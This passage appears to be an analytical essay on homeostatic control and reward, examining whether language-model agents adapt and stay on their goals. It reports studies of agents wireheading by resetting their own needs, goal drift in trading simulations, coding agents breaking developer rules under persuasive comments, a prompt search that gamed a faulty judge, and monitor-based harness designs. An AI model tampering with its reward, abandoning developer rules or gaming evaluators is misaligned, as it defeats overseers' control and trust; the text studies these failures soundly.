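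The homeostatic clause describes the inferior kind of control, since it requires the drift itself to cause the correction. An outdoor thermometer would let the heater respond before the room cooled, but adding one would not help satisfy the clause. Feedback is still worth keeping, because an outdoor thermometer cannot detect an open window, and the controller could respond to one only after the room temperature had drifted. In the cow, the reflex that responds to error serves as a backup.

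The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a more exact result about models. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), it holds that, under suitable conditions, a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of signals only if it contains a working copy of whatever generates them. The heater's running total is a very simple copy of this kind. It holds its value until an error changes it, which matches steady weather, so it can exactly cancel a constant heat loss but not a trend. If the outside temperature rises by half a degree per hour, the room settles off target at 21 degrees, and the controller would need a second running total to remove the error.

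Virgo and colleagues replace the 1970 theorem with one that needs fewer assumptions. They start with a set of acceptable joint states of a machine and its environment, such as all those where the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The machine is a good regulator if, from some acceptable starting states, the joint state stays acceptable forever. They prove that an observer can then interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about the environment that the machine updates consistently in response to its inputs. These beliefs may be trivial. A device with only one internal state can have only one belief, which never changes. This explains how artificial life researchers could build so many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model.

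The observer also supplies the set of acceptable states. A robot's designer might take it from a specification, and a biologist from a hypothesis about an animal's evolution. In both cases, the mathematics can show that the system meets this standard, but the choice of standard needs a separate justification.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

A regulator that learns needs some signal of which actions helped. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that its designer normally decides how to award. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from an animal's needs instead. They describe the animal's internal condition by a list of variables, such as temperature and glucose level, each with a set point. The drive D measures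 how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = D(now) − D(next)

The reward for a drink can depend on how short of water an animal is. Suppose the drive is the square of the shortage, and the reward is the amount by which a drink reduces the drive. An animal that is 4 units short has a drive of 16. Drinking one unit reduces the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. When the animal is only 1 unit short, the same drink reduces the drive from 1 to 0, so the reward is 1. If the animal then drinks another unit, the drive goes back up to 1 and the reward is −1.

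Keramati and Gutkin prove that collecting reward and staying stable are then the same objective, provided that the animal discounts future rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. The total discounted reward can be rearranged as

Σ γᵗ(D_t − D_{t+1}) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the starting drive D₀ is fixed, the system can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of all later drives, which means keeping its internal variables close to their set points.

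Without discounting, the result fails. Over T steps, every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is D₀ − D_T. Two animals might both start with a drive of 4 and end with a drive of 1, but one eats at once while the other lets its drive rise to 100 first. Both collect an undiscounted reward of 3, although the second nearly starved. If γ is 0.9, the first still collects 3, but the second collects −96 + 0.9 × 99, or −6.9.

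The result also assumes that the animal's estimates of what it consumes are unbiased. Animals judge food by taste and smell long before they digest it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals want saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their drive. An animal that maximised this estimated reward could go hungry. An evolved system can therefore fail in the same way as the thermostat with a lamp under it.

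Finally, the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a learner may never find. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their set point, with no information about which actions would help. Over 1,500 trials their average state moved to the set point, and no agent was ever more than 61 units from it. This is encouraging, but the agents had only one internal variable and two actions, which moved it up or down by one unit, so they had almost nothing to learn about the outside world.

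### Learning to act before the error

Homeostatic reinforcement learning can teach a system to anticipate errors as well as correct them. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent rewarded for reducing its drive learned the same response. It developed the kind of regulation that Conant and Ashby considered superior, using only a signal based on error.

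Prediction can also make it worthwhile to leave a set point temporarily. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an infection. The body raises its temperature, which moves it further from the temperature set point in the short term but helps the immune system return to normal. An observer who measured only temperature would conclude that regulation had failed. A homeostatic clause that treated every departure from a set point as a fault would exclude this kind of competence.

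Some targets also require a record of the past. An agent that must collect exactly ten coins should act differently after nine coins than after two, even when standing in the same place. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat homeostatic regulation as the problem of keeping accumulated rewards near a target. They add a running record of past rewards, which they call stock, to the information an agent uses to choose its actions. A single trained agent could then finish the video game Pong with various scores the experimenters specified, instead of always maximizing its score. So a learning program can hold a quantity near a chosen target in a setting more complex than a line of numbers.

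### When the regulated variable leaves out the purpose

Even a well-regulated variable may leave out what matters. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulation based on experiments in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat its food or pass it to a Partner that has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one in ten chance of becoming low at each step. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

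When the Possessor's drive depended only on its own energy, it hardly ever passed food, and the episodes stayed short. Letting it observe the Partner's energy made no difference. It began to help only when Yoshida and Man included the Partner in its drive:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The Possessor passed food only because its drive included the Partner. When it couldn't observe the Partner's energy, it passed food often, including when the Partner didn't need it. When it could, it passed food mainly when the Partner was low on energy.

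The selfish Possessor regulated its own energy correctly by eating, which was always the best action for that variable. If someone had built it to keep both animals fed, their mistake was choosing its own energy as the variable to regulate, and stronger feedback would only have made it eat more reliably. Di Paolo's robots had a similar weakness, since they regulated their neurons and not their approach to the light.

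### The case for bounded objectives

Even if designers sometimes choose the wrong variable, a defender of homeostatic feedback can argue that a homeostatic objective makes such mistakes less dangerous. An agent whose objective is a full stomach has a reason to stop eating once it is full, while an agent that earns a point for every coin always has a reason to get more coins.

Telescoping makes this argument precise. Suppose that an agent has three needs, each measured from 0 to 1 with a set point of 0, and that all three start at 0.5. If the drive is the sum of their squares,

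D₀ = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

The undiscounted total reward is D₀ − D_T, and the final drive D_T cannot be less than zero, so the agent can never collect more than 0.75. Letting a need grow in order to satisfy it again gains nothing, because the penalty for the increase cancels the reward for satisfying it. Discounting does not raise the limit, because it only subtracts more from D₀.

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that homeostatic limits lower the stakes of optimisation and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. They should also weaken the effect of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent penalised for too much of something as well as too little no longer benefits from pushing the measure as high as possible.

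Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks to test whether agents can handle such objectives, all set in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent can sense how much food is in its body and loses points if the amount rises above one threshold or falls below another. Another adds drink, and eating does not make up for thirst. A third adds gold coins, which the agent may collect without limit, to see whether it neglects its bodily needs for them. In a further test, food grows back more slowly as the supply shrinks and never grows back once it is gone, so an agent that eats too greedily destroys its food supply.

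The argument has a logical gap, because limiting an agent's reward does not limit the effort it may make to secure that reward. An agent penalized for overeating is not penalized for storing food, so if it had to stay fed for years, it might still hoard everything it could reach. Having to balance several needs makes hoarding any one thing less attractive, but it also gives the agent more shortages to guard against.

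Pihlakas also claims that specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its objective but not the intention, should not be possible in these environments, because the score depends on several objectives, each with diminishing or bounded value. This may be right for an agent that can change its score only by eating, drinking and collecting, but the argument does not cover an agent that can change the internal readings on which the score depends.

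### Agents that could reset their own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents this ability. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a task reward of nearly 1 for finishing quickly.

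The agents also had three needs, which started at 0.5 and grew over time, with the squared drive described above. Seeing a new view relieved the need to explore, picking up an object relieved the need to grasp, and using a door relieved the need to open. Metoyer chose these needs to lead an agent towards the goal. In some runs, an action that normally did nothing set all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately earned a reward of 0.75, without any progress on the task. Getting a reward by tampering with the signal, instead of doing what it was meant to encourage, is called wireheading.

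With the reset action, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least nine times in ten during the last tenth of its training.

For one version of DoorKey, Metoyer also removed the needs altogether and charged different prices for each reset:

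| Reward and available actions | DoorKey runs solved |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs helped the agent greatly as long as it could relieve them only by acting on the world. Once it could relieve them directly, it failed at the task and did worse than an agent with no needs. Yet the feedback still held its variables near their set points. When Metoyer replayed the agents that had the free reset, their average drive over time was between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start.

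### Why this was a failure of learning

The agents gave up the task even though resetting alone gave less reward than resetting and also solving the task. An agent that never solves the task can collect at most 0.75 in total, while one that resets its needs once and then walks to the goal collects most of that 0.75 plus the task reward. In DoorKey, the shortest solution typically took 17 of the 640 steps, which gives a task reward of about 0.98 before discounting.

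Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each environment. With discounting, and at the growth rates used in the reset experiments, the best solution that included a reset was worth at least 1.46 on every layout, while the DoorKey agents with a free reset earned about 0.7. The optimal agent would have pressed the reset once or twice and still finished the task. Bounding the needs had removed any incentive to abandon the task, as advocates of bounded objectives say it should, but the learning algorithm still failed to find the optimal behavior.

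At the end of training, the agents' choices among the seven actions were still close to random, so it is also inaccurate to say that they learned to cheat. They had hardly learned the task, picking up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opening the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. They had adjusted how often they pressed the reset to how fast their needs grew, pressing it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. A completely random agent would press it on about 14 per cent of steps.

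Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random presses the reset every few steps, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect nearly all of the 0.75. In this explanation, the agent mostly learns when to press, because relief from the reset comes all the time while the reward for reaching the goal comes rarely. This fits the finding that most agents reached the goal by chance early on but never learned to do it reliably. Of 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had learned the task first. But no experiment has tested the explanation, and Metoyer did not measure how much a completely random agent would collect.

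In a simplified version of DoorKey, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents kept pressing reset throughout long episodes and mostly failed. With a penalty of 0.1, they all solved the task, though more slowly than agents without a reset action. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep failing at 0.1. A small penalty was therefore enough, but someone has to know which action to penalize.

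A further experiment had no reset action. When needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents repeatedly dropped and picked up the key, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. At one rate of growth, 18 of 20 did this. Their other two needs rose almost to the maximum, so the habit reduced their total reward. None of the KeyCorridor agents ended up with this habit. The DoorKey result shows that an agent can fail to regulate its needs even when it has no way to tamper with them.

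### How far the result reaches

*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint covering one learning algorithm in two small gridworlds. Almost every run used the same settings. One untested setting controls how strongly the algorithm favours random behaviour, and it could matter a great deal because the agents stayed so close to random. The reset was always available, which may not be true of a real machine. The comparison with optimal policies came after the experiments and assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7 by 7 area. A fault in the program also made it miss door openings at the very start of training.

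Metoyer wrote down predictions before the main experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses were not supported. Several of these were meant to explain why agents fell into bad habits, so the mechanism remains uncertain. The main effect is better supported, because the difference between 0 of 20 and 20 of 20 is too large to attribute to chance and a similar difference appeared in both tasks. The experiments are good evidence that a bounded homeostatic reward does not always keep a learning agent on its task, but they give little indication of how often this would happen in larger systems.

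They do correct an inference from the theory. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem and the 0.75 limit describe what is best under a given reward. A designer who relies on them must also show that the learner will find the best policy, or one close to it, while easier sources of relief are available. The homeostatic clause does not require this.

It is less clear whether Metoyer's agents failed at their own purpose. Their needs were only numbers, so setting the numbers to zero did satisfy those needs, and the task they neglected was the designer's. By contrast, if a robot reset its battery gauge to full, it would stop looking for a charger and its battery would still run out.

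## Do current AI systems meet the definition?

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and in most products they stay the same while people use the model. Formosa and colleagues conclude that language models such as ChatGPT are "fundamentally reactive". In their view, these systems respond mechanically to prompts, cannot learn from experience as it happens, and remain "static", whereas a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings.

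In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, Haidemariam (2026) claims nearly the opposite, that agentic AI systems, which plan and act over many steps, represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental.

Both claims are too general, because the same model can be part of very different systems. It may answer a single prompt, take part in a long conversation, or control an agent that uses tools and keeps notes. In a fourth kind of system, the weights keep changing during use.

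### One call to a language model

Suppose someone sends a model one prompt x and gets one reply y. With weights w, the reply is

y = g(x; w)

and w is the same afterwards. This is a reactive system, as Formosa and colleagues say. Most programs choose tokens partly at random, so the wording of the reply may vary, but the probabilities are the same whenever the prompt is the same.

The model does carry something forward while it writes. Each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

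yᵢ = g(x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁; w)

The unfinished reply therefore works as a temporary state. A model that writes out a long multiplication can use its earlier lines, and may notice and correct a mistake in them. When the reply ends, this state has no effect on the next call unless someone copies the reply into the next prompt. The model also doesn't find out whether its answer was useful. A single call meets the input clause and, briefly, the state clause, but it cannot produce the lasting improvement that the stronger reading of output adjustment requires.

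### A long conversation

In a conversation, the chat program normally sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. This transcript is the state, and it grows with every message and reply. The model's weights stay fixed, so it resembles the device that read its memory from a card. The model is reactive by itself, but the model and the transcript together have state.

Suppose a user complains that the model has written the month before the day, and the model puts the day first in every later date. The model has adapted, in that it now responds to the same request more usefully and will probably continue to do so until the conversation ends. In a new conversation, without the transcript, it would make the same mistake again. Researchers call this kind of temporary change in-context learning. The model's weights are static throughout, but the word "static" doesn't describe the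 conversation.

One experiment shows how much the transcript can matter. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a trading simulation from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model manages investments for a fictional firm. They told models to maximise profit in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation, while emails and news items pushed the models towards cutting carbon emissions. The older model GPT-4o mini gave way to this pressure. After 30 steps, Menon and colleagues gave its transcript to a newer model, which continued for another 10.

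When the newer models started from scratch, they kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. After taking over GPT-4o mini's transcript, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift and generally moved even further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

This experiment combines two of the tests that distinguish adaptive systems from reactive ones, since it gives a model a different history and replaces one part of the system. The drift continued after the model that started it was replaced, so the transcript must have carried it. But the same transcript affected different models differently, so the weights determine how a model responds to its history.

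The handover also shows that in-context learning can make a system worse. Arike and colleagues found something similar when they replaced everything an agent had written in the first part of a simulation with random strings. The more random strings the transcript contained, the worse the agents pursued their goal afterwards. Arike and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because most of the correlations with the agents' usual drift were not statistically significant. Imitating random strings does not serve the agent's purpose, so it is not adaptation.

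*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models cope when conditions change. Five models played a long grid game in which they saw only part of the board, received noisy readings, and had to deal with changes in the game and in their own abilities. Their performance generally fell as the game grew larger. The ranking of the models also changed with the conditions, so a model that did well on the stable version of a task did not reliably adapt best.

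### An agent with tools and stored memory

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) defines a language-model agent as a system that works through a loop of environment, action and feedback, using external tools. Under this definition, memory is useful but does not by itself make a system an agent. The agent's state includes the transcript and whatever the agent has stored elsewhere, such as files, database entries or the variables of a running program. The agent changes this state by writing to it, and people or other programs may change it too.

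*CaveAgent* (2026) keeps an agent's data in a running program, so the model does not have to repeat everything in its transcript. In one test, agents tracked 5 to 25 variables at once. The best models scored 100 per cent throughout, and most scored at least 90.9 per cent. In another test, agents tracked the devices in a home or the figures in a financial account over 40 turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 made no errors, while other models became less accurate as the test went on.

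These results support the claim that current agents can update an internal state, if the running program counts as part of the agent. They do not test adaptation. An agent that records which lights are on is like the lift that records which buttons people have pressed.

Stored memory can support adaptation if the agent records something that improves its later work. For example, a bookkeeping agent might discover that a supplier's prices exclude tax, save a note about it, and read the note before processing the next invoice. Unlike the corrected date format, this improvement would outlast the conversation. It would also remain if the owner replaced the model with another that could follow the note, but it would be lost if someone deleted the note.

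An agent with tools can also measure its errors. For example, a test may fail, a payment may bounce, or a file may be missing. The agent corrects its behaviour only if the model responds suitably to the error, unlike the room heater, whose wiring turns on the heat whenever the temperature is too low.

### A system whose weights keep changing

In continual learning, a system goes on changing its weights while people use it. A model with a single weight shows the principle. Let its output be wx, let d be the output that somebody wants, and let the system change w after each attempt:

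w′ = w + r(d − wx)x

Here r sets the size of the change. If w is 0.5, x is 1, d is 1 and r is 0.1, the error is 0.5 and the new weight is 0.55. On the next attempt with the same input, the error is 0.45. The system therefore uses the measured error to correct its behaviour, and the correction persists through other inputs unless they push the weight back.

This is the clearest case of the stronger reading of output adjustment, and neither "static" nor "reactive" describes it. But the rule reduces only the error it measures. Suppose a trading agent were trained to predict its own transcripts. If it had been buying the wrong shares, its prediction error would fall as it became more likely to buy them again.

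*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a system that changed an agent's prompt but not its weights. A second model judged the agent's work, and an automatic search rewrote the prompt to improve the score. The agent was correctly pointing out missing tax clauses in documents, but a faulty label made this look like a mistake. The search therefore removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which improved the agent's score but made its work worse.

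That loop measured success by the false score, so the loss of the rules counted as progress. Someone or something outside the loop had to compare the agent's work with the actual task. The case resembles that of the homeostatic agents that reset their own needs, except that here the measurement was faulty and the agent had not tampered with it.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

All four cases leave open whether anything keeps a system pursuing its objective. Arike and colleagues designed their simulation to measure goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. The agent buys and sells shares each quarter. Some shares suit the goal in its system prompt and others suit a competing goal, so its purchases show which goal it is following.

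For each test, Arike and colleagues first ran a baseline without pressure. They then calculated

drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into suitable shares in the baseline, and φ_e is the same share in the test. If the agent invests 80 per cent suitably in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

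They tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) with 20 random seeds, each fixing a different selection of messages. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case.

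Some of the drift under the plain prompt may have come from a reasonable reading of the instructions. A portfolio manager who is told to maximise profit and then hears from colleagues and investors who care about emissions might think the firm wants a compromise. The high scores show that messages can change what an agent does, but they do not prove that it lost track of a clear objective.

In a second test with a clear objective, the agent had to pursue profit for a time as a means to reducing emissions, then return to reducing emissions once the firm's assets passed a certain value. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, and after 64 steps it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell old shares. In general, the models were worse at selling unsuitable shares than at avoiding new ones.

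Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted simply because their instructions were far back in the text. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. Together with the random-string test, this suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions.

Imitation of this kind keeps an agent on its objective as long as its earlier actions were right. If they were wrong, it makes further wrong actions more likely, which is positive feedback. The two models that drifted further after taking over GPT-4o mini's transcript behaved this way. The emails continued during those 10 steps and may have contributed to the drift, but the same models had resisted them when starting from scratch.

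### Drift in newer models

Menon and colleagues used a different score, which makes it easier to see whether an agent recovers. If S is the amount currently invested in suitable shares, M the amount in unsuitable ones and B the total budget, then

drift = 0.5 − 0.5(S − M)/B

On the newer score, an agent with 70 per cent of its budget in suitable shares and 30 per cent in unsuitable ones gets 0.3. Suppose an agent receives 100 dollars a quarter and buys unsuitable shares for five quarters, then sells them and buys only suitable ones for another five. If prices stay the same, it finishes at zero. The earlier score adds up everything the agent has done, so it still shows drift of about a third, assuming a perfect baseline. The newer score is the better test of the homeostatic clause because that clause is about recovery.

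By this measure, some newer models correct their course. GPT-5.1 was the only one to return consistently to zero within 10 steps of taking over from GPT-4o mini after a long phase spent on a different goal. It evidently compared the goal in its prompt with the shares it held and sold the ones that did not fit, so in this task the deviation led to the correction.

Several other models identified the right goal but only partly acted on it. They put new money into suitable shares but kept the unsuitable ones, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget. In terms of a feedback loop, they detected the gap between the portfolio and the goal but did too little to close it. Clearer wording helped in some cases, especially with GPT-5 mini, so not all of this was a failure of control.

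Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt itself. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they rewrote its prompt as though the goal had always been to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode continued to maximise profit, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length before acting.

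The models that switched followed their current instructions, while the others kept to the purpose that had guided them so far. It is hard to say which did better under the adaptive definition, under which feedback should hold a machine to its purposes. The definition doesn't specify whether those purposes are in the prompt or in the system's established way of acting.

Training may supply a third candidate. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments arguing against the rule. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the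 model drifted from the rule much less.

GPT-5 mini drifted away from its purpose if that purpose was to follow the developer's rule, but towards it if the purpose was to write secure code, which its training may have taught it to value. Grok Code Fast 1 moved in a less safe direction, breaking a privacy rule when comments stressed the usefulness of personal data. Saebo and colleagues used small codebases and somewhat artificial rules, and a few of the violations that occurred without any pressure may have been ordinary mistakes.

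These experiments cover a limited set of tasks, and their results go out of date quickly. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best model. The handover showed that a test can look solved in one form but remain unsolved in another. When Menon and colleagues moved the handover to a simulated emergency room, they found that its effect depended heavily on the environment.

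### Tasks with set points

The trading experiments give an agent a goal but no internal variable to regulate. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested something closer to homeostasis. It removed the grids from Pihlakas's earlier benchmarks and described each situation to a language model in a few lines of text. In one task, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target, and in another, several quantities at once. In a third, it had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, and in a fourth, it had to balance goods that became less valuable the more it had of them.

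Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in 10 trials of 100 steps. After each step, the model received the current quantities and a reward. The reward fell when a regulated quantity was too high or too low, so the model did not have to work out for itself that more could be worse.

The models often did well for many steps and appeared to understand the task. Then some began to ignore the targets. They increased a quantity without limit, focused on one objective and neglected the others, or repeated a pattern from their earlier actions. They usually did not recover, even though the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, was far from full.

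A reactive rule like the room heater's should keep a single quantity near its target by consuming more when the quantity is low and less when it is high. The language models could read the same information, but the error did not reliably change what they did, so showing a system its error does not by itself give it homeostatic feedback.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers, which maximise one thing without limit. The cause is unknown. Imitation of earlier actions would explain the repeated patterns, but it does not obviously explain why the models took too much and neglected other objectives. Both models were small and from 2024, and some trials succeeded to the end. The paper describes individual failures step by step without giving total scores, so it is better evidence of how such systems can fail than of how often they do.

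### Where corrections come from

Uncorrected mistakes are a particular problem in long tasks. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* notes that failures such as lost connections and changed web pages compound over a long sequence of actions. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and one mistake ruins the task, an agent has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps. If it could detect and undo half its mistakes, the chance would rise to about 61 per cent.

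*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several language-model agents worked together. Most mistakes occurred early, often as a bad decision or a made-up fact about the state of the task. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. The agents detected a problem in a third of the runs but never removed its effects. In one part of the data, the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) ended nearly half of the runs, and no agent decided to stop.

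This sample contains only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded, so it would not be among the 95. The result shows that detecting an error is often not enough, but not how often agents correct themselves.

Adding an agent to check the others does not always solve the problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which one agent searches for an answer and another verifies it. The verifier may keep rejecting answers that are already good enough, and repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. In these cases the feedback works, but it serves the verifier's role at the expense of the whole task.

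*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes building the missing control around the model. It treats the language model as an unreliable part and relies on the harness and a set of monitors to keep the whole system dependable. The design borrows two loops from Ashby. The inner loop brings the agent back to its task, and if that keeps failing, the outer loop revises how the system represents its goal. The paper describes the outer loop as an open engineering problem.

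The outer loop differs from Ashby's in that it can revise the goal, whereas the homeostat changed its behaviour but kept the same limits. A system that revises its goal after repeated failure could eliminate the error by choosing an easier goal. This might be sensible if the original goal was impossible or badly worded, but the system would need some standard for telling a better statement of the goal from an easier one.

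Keeping an agent to its objective can also cause harm if the objective leaves something out. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 economic cases. The pressure to act unsafely came from a user, from other parties, or from the agent's own pursuit of a performance target. Every model committed violations, with overall rates from 8.5 to 40.6 per cent. An agent could commit a violation in pursuit of its target without drifting from that target. The rates combine all three sources of pressure, so they do not show how many of the violations came from pursuing the target.

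### What depends on the boundary

Some of these results depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The model alone has fixed weights, and its memory is outside it. If the system includes the transcript and stored files, that memory is part of its internal state. If it also includes the people who run the model, their corrections come from inside the system too.

| Clause | Model alone, with fixed weights | Model with its transcript and memory | Model with its operators |
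|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State update | Only while it writes a reply | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting improvement | No | Yes in some tasks, while the record lasts | Yes, including through new training |
| Purpose | Whatever its training and prompt supply | The same, and possibly its own past actions | The operators' purposes |
| Homeostatic feedback | No | In some models and tasks | Yes, if people notice the error and act on it |

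The middle column is the fairest basis for judging a working agent, because the transcript and stored memory affect every action it takes. Formosa and colleagues' claim is wrong about systems with this boundary, though it is right about a single call. Their point about reflective autonomy, that such systems cannot examine their own values, is stronger. Sarma (2026) goes further in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, arguing that models trained to maximise human approval cannot be governed by norms at all.

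Counting the operators as part of the system makes the homeostatic clause too easy to satisfy, because any machine with a supervisor would then meet it. Treating Barandiaran's chick and the mother that warms it as one system would not show that the chick regulates its own temperature. The wider boundary would also make a model more autonomous the more often people intervened, whereas on the operator-centred view more intervention means less autonomy.

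After redrawing the line, we still have to choose the period over which to look for an improvement. A user who looks at one conversation would count the corrected date format as adaptation, but a developer who compares many conversations would not. We also have to decide whether the purpose comes from the prompt, the training or the agent's earlier actions.

Haidemariam describes agentic systems as operationally closed, meaning that they stay coherent as their circumstances change. But they are not precarious in the biological sense, because a trading agent's weights and files stay on a disk whether it makes a profit or loses everything. GPT-5.1's corrections in the simulation are evidence of the kind of homeostatic feedback that the adaptive definition requires, but the model's survival did not depend on them.
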